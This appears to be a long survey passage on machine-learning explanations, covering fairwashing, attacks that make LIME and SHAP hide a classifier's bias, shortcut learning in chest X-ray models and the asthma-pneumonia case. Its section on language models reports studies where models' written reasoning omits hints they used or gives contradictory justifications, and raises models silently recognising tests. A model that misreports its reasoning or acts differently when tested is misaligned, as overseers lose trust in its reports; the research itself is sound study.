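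In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies to rankings of features by overall importance. Income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated in lending data, so one training run may produce a network that relies on income and the next an equally accurate one that relies on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them, while a fixed ranking is wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie. They found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

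Each SHAP ranking may be right about its own network. The proposed remedy is to average the scores over 25 or more retrained models and report ties where features are interchangeable. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter for predicting default. It is less useful to an applicant who was refused, because the decision came from only one of those networks.

### Explanations that hide a model's faults

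The cases so far involve no intent to deceive. But a company that fears an audit has a motive to choose a flattering explanation, and the law rarely specifies what a valid one is. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice and defined it as promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) measured how faithful a surrogate can be while appearing less than half as unfair as the black box it supposedly explains. Such surrogates kept fidelity above 92% on data about incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit card defaults. The credit card figure is less alarming than it looks, because those black boxes had gaps of only one to four percentage points between men and women, which are easy to halve. The bound on fidelity was lowest on the reoffending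 data, where the gaps between Black and white defendants were 14 to 31 points. Even so, the misleading surrogates lost little fidelity compared with honest ones of the same type, and they still worked on people and models they weren't made for. An auditor who checks only fidelity would probably not notice that a surrogate understates the black box's unfairness.

Feature attributions have the same weakness. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier deciding purely by race can be made to produce harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that some combinations of the two methods detect the hidden bias substantially better than either alone. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) showed that partial dependence plots can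 also be made to hide a model's bias. Guidelines for US state insurance regulators call for insurers to supply plots of this general kind when they set prices with tree-based models.

These attacks on LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots are designed to hide a model's discrimination, but the model still discriminates against real people, so a comparison of its decisions on real records would show the disparity. An auditor who has the choice should ask for the decisions before asking for an explanation.

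### When language models explain themselves

A language model can write its own explanation, either as reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought") or in reply to a question afterwards. The model generates this text in the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that it describes what caused the answer, even though it reads like a first-hand account.

Researchers usually test this by adding something to the input that influences the model's answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning can also be unfaithful without hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin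 and colleagues found that models sometimes answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and again when asked whether Y is greater than X, with a plausible argument each time. Stated reasoning can also conceal bias in hiring decisions.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It uses an automated system to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and experiment on it. The system collects 30 responses to each prompt, picks out something unexpected, and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which edits remove the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", but it could return 11 when "max" was 10 and "min" was 2. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared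 in 1 of 30 responses.

Another case shows that written reasoning can leave out a factor that influenced the model's choice. Experimenters asked a model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the experimenters moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

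Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to score explanations by whether they help predict the result of an edit. They gave another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Then they repeated this with one of three tools that describe the first model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions, even with different predictors or settings. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For the tool that describes activations in full sentences, the output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

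The same kinds of tools do help people find behaviours that researchers have planted in a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour stands out as foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural one is already in the prompt, among many other things. Their test leaves out tools that alter activations, since using those would come close to running the experiment. Every behaviour they studied also had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt. People need the tools most where no such edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. The result is only indirect evidence against the tools in those cases.

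The models' explanations of themselves did no better. Without special training, they didn't help any of five other models predict the effects of edits. Training on the experimental findings made the explanations more specific, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the confident details were often wrong. For example, in one test the user's opinion sometimes changed the verdict that Qwen3-8B, the smaller of two models, gave on a moral dispute. Before training, the model almost never cited that opinion as a reason. Afterwards, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected the verdict and 82% of those where it hadn't.

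The models did much better when trained simply to answer yes or no on whether a given edit would change their behaviour. But a second model trained on the same facts about the first predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that the models were introspecting. Karvonen and colleagues contrast these results with those of Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that self-explanations do help people or programs predict a model's classifications of structured tables. Perhaps models explain themselves better when the possible reasons are limited to a short list of columns.

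### What readers do with an explanation

A faithful explanation also has to affect what people do. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, review two experiments in which people tried to predict an image network's answers. Saliency maps didn't help in one and helped only weakly in the other. Leavitt and Morcos suspect that the maps may look meaningful to people but have little to do with the network, which would fit the edge detector result.

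Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ruled out that possibility by using a linear model, whose workings were not in doubt. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its arithmetic or only its prediction. Those who saw the two-feature arithmetic were best at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than other participants did. When the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, participants who could see the arithmetic were worse at correcting the mistake, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

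This complicates Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposed evaluation scheme. Predicting a model's output is one of their standard simplified tasks, and here success at it came with no improvement, or even worse performance, on the task that mattered.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing predictions from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the predictions came with a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

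The clinicians also saw predictions from models that the team had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without heatmaps, these predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps should have revealed the bias, since they could highlight parts of the image unrelated to the disease, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them, and the difference could be due to chance. The study directly tested whether experts who see bad reasons will reject the conclusion, and they mostly didn't. However, it used short online cases, so it may understate how carefully clinicians check a prediction about a patient in front of them.

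An unfaithful explanation can do more damage. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender, along with a misleading explanation that left both out and cited factors such as earlier jail terms. They showed these to 41 people with expertise in law and criminal justice. Because the explanation hid the reasons the experts would have objected to, they were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system when they saw the explanation than when they saw the real rules.

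Later work suggests when explanations help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze unaided, and when they had more money at stake. Clinicians mostly can't check a heatmap on an X-ray the way anyone can check a path drawn through a maze, because the heatmap marks a region without giving them a claim to check.

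Outside the laboratory, however, people may have incentives not to look for mistakes in an explanation. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a summary of a case study of COMPAS, argues that a judge who agrees with a high risk score can use it as a defence, while one who departs from it takes the blame alone. An explanation such as "prior arrests" then gives the judge a ready-made justification. This is an argument about institutions, and it does not measure how judges behave.

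### Rudin's case for readable models

Given the failures of post hoc explanation, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use intrinsically interpretable models if possible. Rudin and colleagues argue that a surrogate must sometimes differ from the black box, because if it always matched, people would use it instead. When an explanation contradicts common sense, it can be hard to tell whether the surrogate or the black box is at fault. A rule list or small decision tree avoids this problem because the model is itself the explanation.

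Rudin and colleagues find no scientific evidence for the usual objection that readable models are generally less accurate. On tables of meaningful features, most methods perform about equally well, and neural networks generally have no advantage. Rudin and colleagues' explanation is that many problems have a large set of different models with close to the lowest possible error, and a larger set is more likely to include simple ones. COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, which creates many chances for typing errors, yet it seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of variables.

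Poor search methods may also have made readable models seem less accurate than they can be. The traditional way to build a decision tree picks one split at a time and never revisits a bad one. On a classic test problem, it produced a tree with 16 endpoints that got 69% of new cases right. A newer algorithm that optimises the whole tree found one with 9 endpoints that got 73% right. Rudin was on the team that built the lending model with ten readable sub-scores, which matched or beat the neural networks on the FICO records.

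So for loans, bail and many medical risk scores, the burden of proof should probably fall on whoever wants to use a black box. Interpretable models are harder to compute, however. Methods that find the best possible decision tree can take minutes for a few thousand records with tens of yes-or-no features, and the time often grows exponentially with the number of features. Rudin and colleagues also exempt low-stakes decisions, as Doshi-Velez and Kim do, and tasks where a person can easily check and correct the result.

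The apartment experiment is a problem for this position too, because it used exactly the kind of model that Rudin recommends. Readability guaranteed that the explanation was true, but it didn't get people to notice the model's mistakes. Rudin and colleagues claim only that a readable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and it may well lead them to distrust it.

The argument is weaker for data that isn't in tables. Rudin and colleagues grant that neural networks currently have an advantage on images, sound and text, and for these they recommend networks with interpretable parts. One type classifies a picture by comparing pieces of it with pieces of training images, and displays the comparisons. They report that such networks perform as well as ordinary ones on difficult vision benchmarks. But these networks are interpretable in a looser sense than the two printed loan rules, because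 a person can see which pieces the network compared without knowing which features made them count as similar.

The advice also doesn't help someone who has to judge a model that another organisation chose, as auditors and applicants normally do. No readable model comes close to doing what large language models do, so people who use them can't switch to one. They have to rely on explanations that may be wrong, or on experiments like those Karvonen and colleagues ran, which can detect a cause only if a person or program varies it.

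## Finding spurious correlations before they cause errors

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels in the training data, and the model can use any pattern that helps. Some patterns predict the label only because of how people collected the data. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a marker on the image. A model can then score well at spotting illness by detecting the marker. A correlation like this, which can't be relied on to hold in other data, is spurious, and researchers call a model's reliance on it a shortcut.

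Researchers also call reliance on spurious correlations Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions and do sums. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to slight changes in the questioner's face and couldn't answer when he couldn't see it. More tests with the face in view would not have revealed this.

### One shortcut at two hospitals

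Suppose a model has to decide which patients have pneumonia, and half of them do. Each X-ray contains two clues. One is a real sign in the lungs, which matches the correct diagnosis for 85% of patients at any hospital. The other is a mark from the scanner, which matches the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients at the hospital that supplied the training data, but for only 50% at a new hospital. Errors in the two clues are independent.

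| Model | Accuracy at the training hospital | Accuracy at the new hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the scanner mark | 95% | 50% |
| Follows the lung sign | 85% | 85% |

It might seem that a good model would combine the clues. But when they conflict at the training hospital, the odds that the mark is right are

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.15}{0.05\times 0.85}\approx 3.4 \text{ to } 1$$

The most accurate model possible on these data always follows the mark, and it would be about 77% confident when the clues conflict. At the new hospital, the clues conflict for half the patients, and the mark is right for only 15% of those patients.

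Developers usually test a model on cases held out at random from the same data. The mark agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of those patients too, so a bigger test set only measures the misleading 95% more precisely. This makes a shortcut harder to find by random testing than the one-in-a-million rule, which enough tests would eventually trigger. With the right data, however, a shortcut is much easier to catch. Twenty patients from the new hospital would probably be enough, since a model that does no better than a coin flip gets 15 or more of them right only about 2% of the time.

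The difference between the two hospitals is a distribution shift, and it has to be fairly large to cause visible harm. If the mark still matched 90% of diagnoses at the new hospital, the shortcut would be more accurate than the real sign there too.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of failure structural, because the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. They cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous.

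D'Amour and colleagues study a different situation, in which a model that uses the right features would score just as well as one that uses a shortcut. If the lung sign in the example were also right for 95% of patients, a model would score equally well using either clue, and chance during training might determine which one it used. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good test scores.

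In one experiment, researchers trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary details such as starting weights. The networks got 76% of ordinary test photographs right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. Pairs of networks disagreed on 25% of the ordinary photographs in a set of 113 categories, and on 51% of new photographs that showed objects from those categories in more varied settings. A larger network that had first trained on a much bigger dataset was more accurate, but its versions also varied far more on some kinds of damaged image than on ordinary ones.

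The team found subtler differences in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions, again trained from different random starts, varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from the four familiar types. Two versions' predicted probabilities were almost equally reliable on the familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

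Readable models can rely on spurious correlations too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. The models performed similarly on British people, who made up the training data, but their performance varied much more on other people. The models' scores on the two groups had a correlation of only 0.135. Anyone could see which variants a model used, but not which ones would still predict eye pressure in other populations.

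D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviours that the usual score leaves out. A team can score subgroups separately, test on data that differ in a chosen way, or alter single inputs and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. These tests need only black-box access, but someone has to think of what might change, such as the camera used.

### The tank and the husky

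Guidotti and colleagues give two examples of accurate classifiers that had learned spurious correlations in their training data. In the first, which is probably a legend, the military trained a classifier to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones, and it failed in the field because the enemy photographs were taken on overcast days and the friendly ones on sunny days. In the second, a classifier that researchers had made bad on purpose told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

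Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the tank story going back to the early 1990s. The versions differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows, time of day or film development. None leads back to a report of the original work.

In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their image processing removed overall brightness, so the system may not have been able to make the famous mistake of relying on brightness to detect tanks.

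In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk on detecting tanks about half a century earlier and suggesting afterwards that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Branwen infers, partly by guesswork, that the talk concerned Kanal's project and that people repeated Fredkin's suggestion until they treated it as a finding. Because the project's results were secret, nobody corrected the mistake. In 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the story twice, calling it a "legend" in an article with Stuart Dreyfus but not in a book.

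The husky classifier comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the ten were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow.

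| | Before seeing explanations | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can turn a suspicion into a firm belief, but weaker evidence that it can uncover something unexpected. The shortcut was easy to see and name, both telltale mistakes were among the ten pictures, and almost half the students had thought of snow without help. The experiment also did not include a sound classifier, so it could not measure how often explanations make people suspicious of a good model.

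### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Medical imaging provides better-documented cases. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a healthcare network in Indiana. A model they trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

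Pneumonia was present in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at an X-ray, would score 0.861 on the combined set. Outside data exposed the problem, but the team also found it with a simpler check that needs no outside data. They scored the two hospitals separately, because knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it. The same network then got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

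Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

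Although a network can recognise the hospital, the pneumonia model may not have done so. The team tested this by building training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. A stronger link between hospital and disease raised the model's score at the hospitals it was trained on and lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but this experiment is still the most direct evidence of the shortcut.

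Using X-rays from a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

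DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined an even more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many early COVID-19 models learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from a hospital system in Spain. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance, and simpler models did no better.

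The outside test revealed a problem but not its cause, so the team used saliency maps, which highlighted the lungs but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of images. They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it often added or removed markers too.

They then tested these leads by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and compared the effect with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for that image by about a million. The reverse swap divided the odds for the positive image by almost 300. Leavitt and Morcos recommend using interpretability methods this way, to generate hypotheses that researchers then test by other means.

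DeGrave and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on outside data alone. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a model that uses it will pass a test on outside data. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. These patients' X-rays often show a chest tube because doctors have already begun treatment, and a network may learn to detect the tube. It could do well at any hospital where this is common but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need a diagnosis.

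### Watermarks and models without labels

Pascal VOC 2007 is a public collection of photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used explanations to show that a classifier trained on it was recognising horses by a watermark on some of the horse pictures. Test pictures from the same collection also had the watermark, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem. Testing on horse photographs from another source would have revealed it, if someone had seen a reason to retest the classifier.

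*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) returned to the same pictures with a method that shows which parts of a heatmap are certain and which may be noise. The method marked the watermark with high certainty, and in another picture it marked the person riding the horse. New photographs might not expose reliance on the rider, because photographs from any source often show people riding horses. Exposing it would take pictures of horses without riders, or of people riding something else.

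Unlike these classifiers, which learned from labels, unsupervised models learn structure from unlabelled data, and other models may build on what they have learned. Kauffmann and colleagues, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), report that shortcuts are widespread in unsupervised models too. They found these shortcuts by tracing outputs back through a network's layers to the parts of the input that mattered. Outside tests are harder to arrange for unsupervised models because there may be no single task to score. A team could test one application at a new site and learn little about the others that depend on the same underlying model.

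*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already examined models that flag unusual images, such as pictures of faulty products. Researchers compared the regions that influenced each model with regions that people had marked as abnormal. Every model they tested sometimes flagged an image for the wrong reason, and the models went wrong in different ways. This check can find a shortcut without data from other sources, but only if someone has marked the abnormal regions in advance.

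### When nobody knows what to look for

In most of these cases, people looked at explanations of images that contained the shortcut and recognised it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without those advantages. They planted three signals in training images: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis and recognised dog breeds. The researchers counted a model as spurious only if adding the signal to an image switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

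When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the heatmaps generally highlighted it. They were much less reliable for the blur, which is not an object that a map can outline. On images without the tag, the heatmaps had no tag to highlight and gave no clear sign of a fault. The maps from spurious and normal models differed somewhat, but an engineer with only one model has no normal version to compare it with.

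Heatmaps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For dog pictures with a tag, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on the model that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 on the model that ignored it. A person who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model was using it.

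The team also tested two other kinds of explanation. The first measures how much a model depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "stripes". It found the tag and the stripes when users asked about them, with fewer false alarms, but missed the blur. The second lists the training images that most influenced an output, and its success also depended on the user picking the right image to ask about.

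Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations or warning, the median rating was 4 for both the normal and the spurious model. With any of the three types of explanation, the rating for the spurious model fell to 3. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because people did not clearly reject the model. The explanations did make people warier, though the list of training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much. When the researchers told participants about possible spurious signals, only the concept method lowered the median to 2.

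*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same scale. It concludes, more hopefully, that some may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. But distinguishing models with spurious correlations from clean ones in an experiment is easier than judging a single model whose history is unknown.

The husky and dog-breed results are compatible. The students could see the snow, and two of the model's mistakes pointed to it. Explanations seem to work well for confirming a visible shortcut when people have the right examples, but poorly as a general way to search for shortcuts. An engineer who doesn't know what to look for should probably start by testing the model on data from a different source, then use explanations on the cases where it fails.

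Spurious correlations are harder to find in language models, because the training text is so varied that it is often unclear what would count as a "different source." Automated prompt editing, as in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, is one alternative, since nobody has to suspect a particular cause beforehand. It can search for shortcuts much faster than a person, but it finds only those that one of its edits happens to disturb.

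### Repairing a shortcut

Once people know about a shortcut, they can try to remove it from the data. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a shortcut already present in a widely used set of online discussion posts. The posts include headers and authors' names, which help a classifier tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The researchers' classifier got 94.0% of held-out posts right, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects. After they removed many of the misleading features, a new version got 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the web pages right.

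They then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to repair the original classifier. The workers saw LIME explanations for ten posts and crossed out words that seemed irrelevant to religion. The team retrained the classifier without those words and repeated the process twice with new workers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total. The resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages, which none of the workers had seen. Explanations worked well here because people can easily recognise that a word such as an author's name is irrelevant and delete it.

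The features that identify a hospital can't be listed and deleted from an X-ray the way words can from a text, especially when most of the image reveals the hospital. Balancing the training set, as Zech and colleagues did, may be a better remedy. If pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, recognising the hospital no longer helps a model predict it, so nobody has to find every identifying feature, though someone still has to know that hospital is the variable to balance.

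Balancing was impossible for the early COVID-19 datasets, in which each source had only positive or only negative cases. Some training methods try to make a model ignore the source of its data. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods can't work when source and disease coincide perfectly, because a model that can't distinguish the sources can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. They recommend collecting data that match the patients the model will be used on, and training the model to measure visible signs of disease instead of predicting a test result.

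Other researchers check the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, that property is an available shortcut. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV. DeGrave and colleagues took positive X-rays from a collection of the same name and paired them with negatives from elsewhere. Combining a clean dataset with another can thus introduce a shortcut.

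*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free software for a broader check. The software produces statistics on a large collection of X-rays and selects a subset for manual review. According to the accompanying article, adding more data does not necessarily cure shortcut learning, as in the worked example, where more patients from the first hospital would only reinforce the shortcut of following the scanner mark.

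If a team can't fix the data, combining models may help. In the anomaly detection study, averaging several flawed models reduced the problem and improved the results, presumably because their shortcuts differed. Averaging would do little to correct a shortcut that all the models share, such as a watermark on every positive image.

Repairs can be hard to justify to anyone who judges models by their usual test scores. On the original tests, cleaning the discussion posts lowered the score of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier by more than five points, and balancing the hospitals lowered the pneumonia model's score from 0.899 to 0.739. D'Amour and colleagues are more optimistic about underspecified cases, where a model with the right features can score as well as one with the wrong ones. In structural cases the loss is unavoidable, so a developer who compares the two versions on the original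 test will choose the one with the shortcut.

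## What a model's logic shows about causes

A model can be free of spurious correlations and still mislead the people who act on it, because a feature may reliably predict an outcome, at every hospital and in every year, without causing it. This is a serious problem when someone uses the model to decide what to do, rather than only to forecast.

Both surveys list causality among the qualities people want from a model, but they define it differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim mean that when changing an input changes the prediction, the same change would alter the outcome in the real system. Guidotti and colleagues ask only whether controlled changes to the input affect the model's behaviour. When the loan applicant gets her credit limit raised, her lower debt ratio turns a refusal into an approval without making her any more likely to repay, so the model meets only the second standard.

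In *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”*, Zhao (2024) calls these two tasks "explaining a machine" and "explaining the real world". Anyone with black-box access can make progress on the first task by changing the inputs and looking at the outputs. The second takes knowledge that the model may not contain. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that an explanation can still help, because a reader may notice that the model's reasons don't fit any plausible causal structure. This happened in a medical project in the 1990s.

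### Asthma and pneumonia

Researchers on that project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. But the researchers decided not to use the networks on patients, because of what a different model had learned from the same data.

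That model was a set of rules, less accurate but readable. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the model produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This care was apparently so effective that asthmatic patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

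An example with invented numbers shows what could have gone wrong. Suppose a hospital's records cover 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 9,000 without. All the asthmatic patients went to intensive care, and 50 of them (5%) died. Among the others, 990 (11%) died. A model trained on these records will put an asthmatic patient's risk at 5%. The hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%. If one in five asthmatic patients would die without hospital care, 200 of the next 1,000 asthmatic patients will die instead of 50.

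No test on the old records would have revealed the problem, because the 5% figure is also right for held-out patients. It would be right at another hospital too, if doctors there treat asthma the same way, so the problem is harder to catch than the scanner mark that failed at a new hospital. The prediction becomes wrong only when the hospital acts on it and withdraws the treatment that made it true.

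The correlation was real, but the model estimated how likely a patient was to die given the care such patients usually get, while the hospital needed to know how likely the patient was to die if sent home. Caruana points out that the same model would suit an insurer deciding how much money to set aside, since the insurer isn't planning to change anyone's treatment.

The data alone could not have shown whether asthma protects people from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists the 46 features in one of the project's datasets. They cover medical history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-rays, but not the treatment that followed. The records could therefore look the same whether the asthma or the treatment protected patients. The doctors could tell the difference because they knew how hospitals treat asthma, but they would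 not have seen the rule without a readable model.

The researchers chose logistic regression for the planned trial. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight for asthma. They could have repaired the neural networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried because they didn't know what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Nobody confirmed that the networks had learned even the asthma pattern. The researchers reasonably inferred it because a weaker method had found it.

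Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up one risk graph for each feature and a heatmap for each of ten pairs of features. Its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods they compared, slightly ahead of logistic regression (0.843) and a black box that combines many decision trees (0.846). The graphs again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. The old rules had revealed only one of at least three suspicious patterns, so a readable model can't be relied on to show everything another model may have learned.

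An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it treats asthma as irrelevant, which the doctors thought was wrong. Redrawing it requires a number that can't be estimated from the records, because they contain so few asthmatic patients who went without prompt care. The repaired model therefore depends partly on medical judgement. Caruana warns against removing asthma from the data before training. One likely reason is that other features, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information, so the pattern would spread across several graphs and be harder to spot.

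Other graphs prompted guesses that nobody has tested. The risk of death jumps at about age 67, perhaps because retirement changes people's insurance or habits. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently, or perhaps by chance. Caruana and colleagues write that their model "is not causal" and leave it to experts to explain the patterns it has learned.

### When a plot has a causal reading

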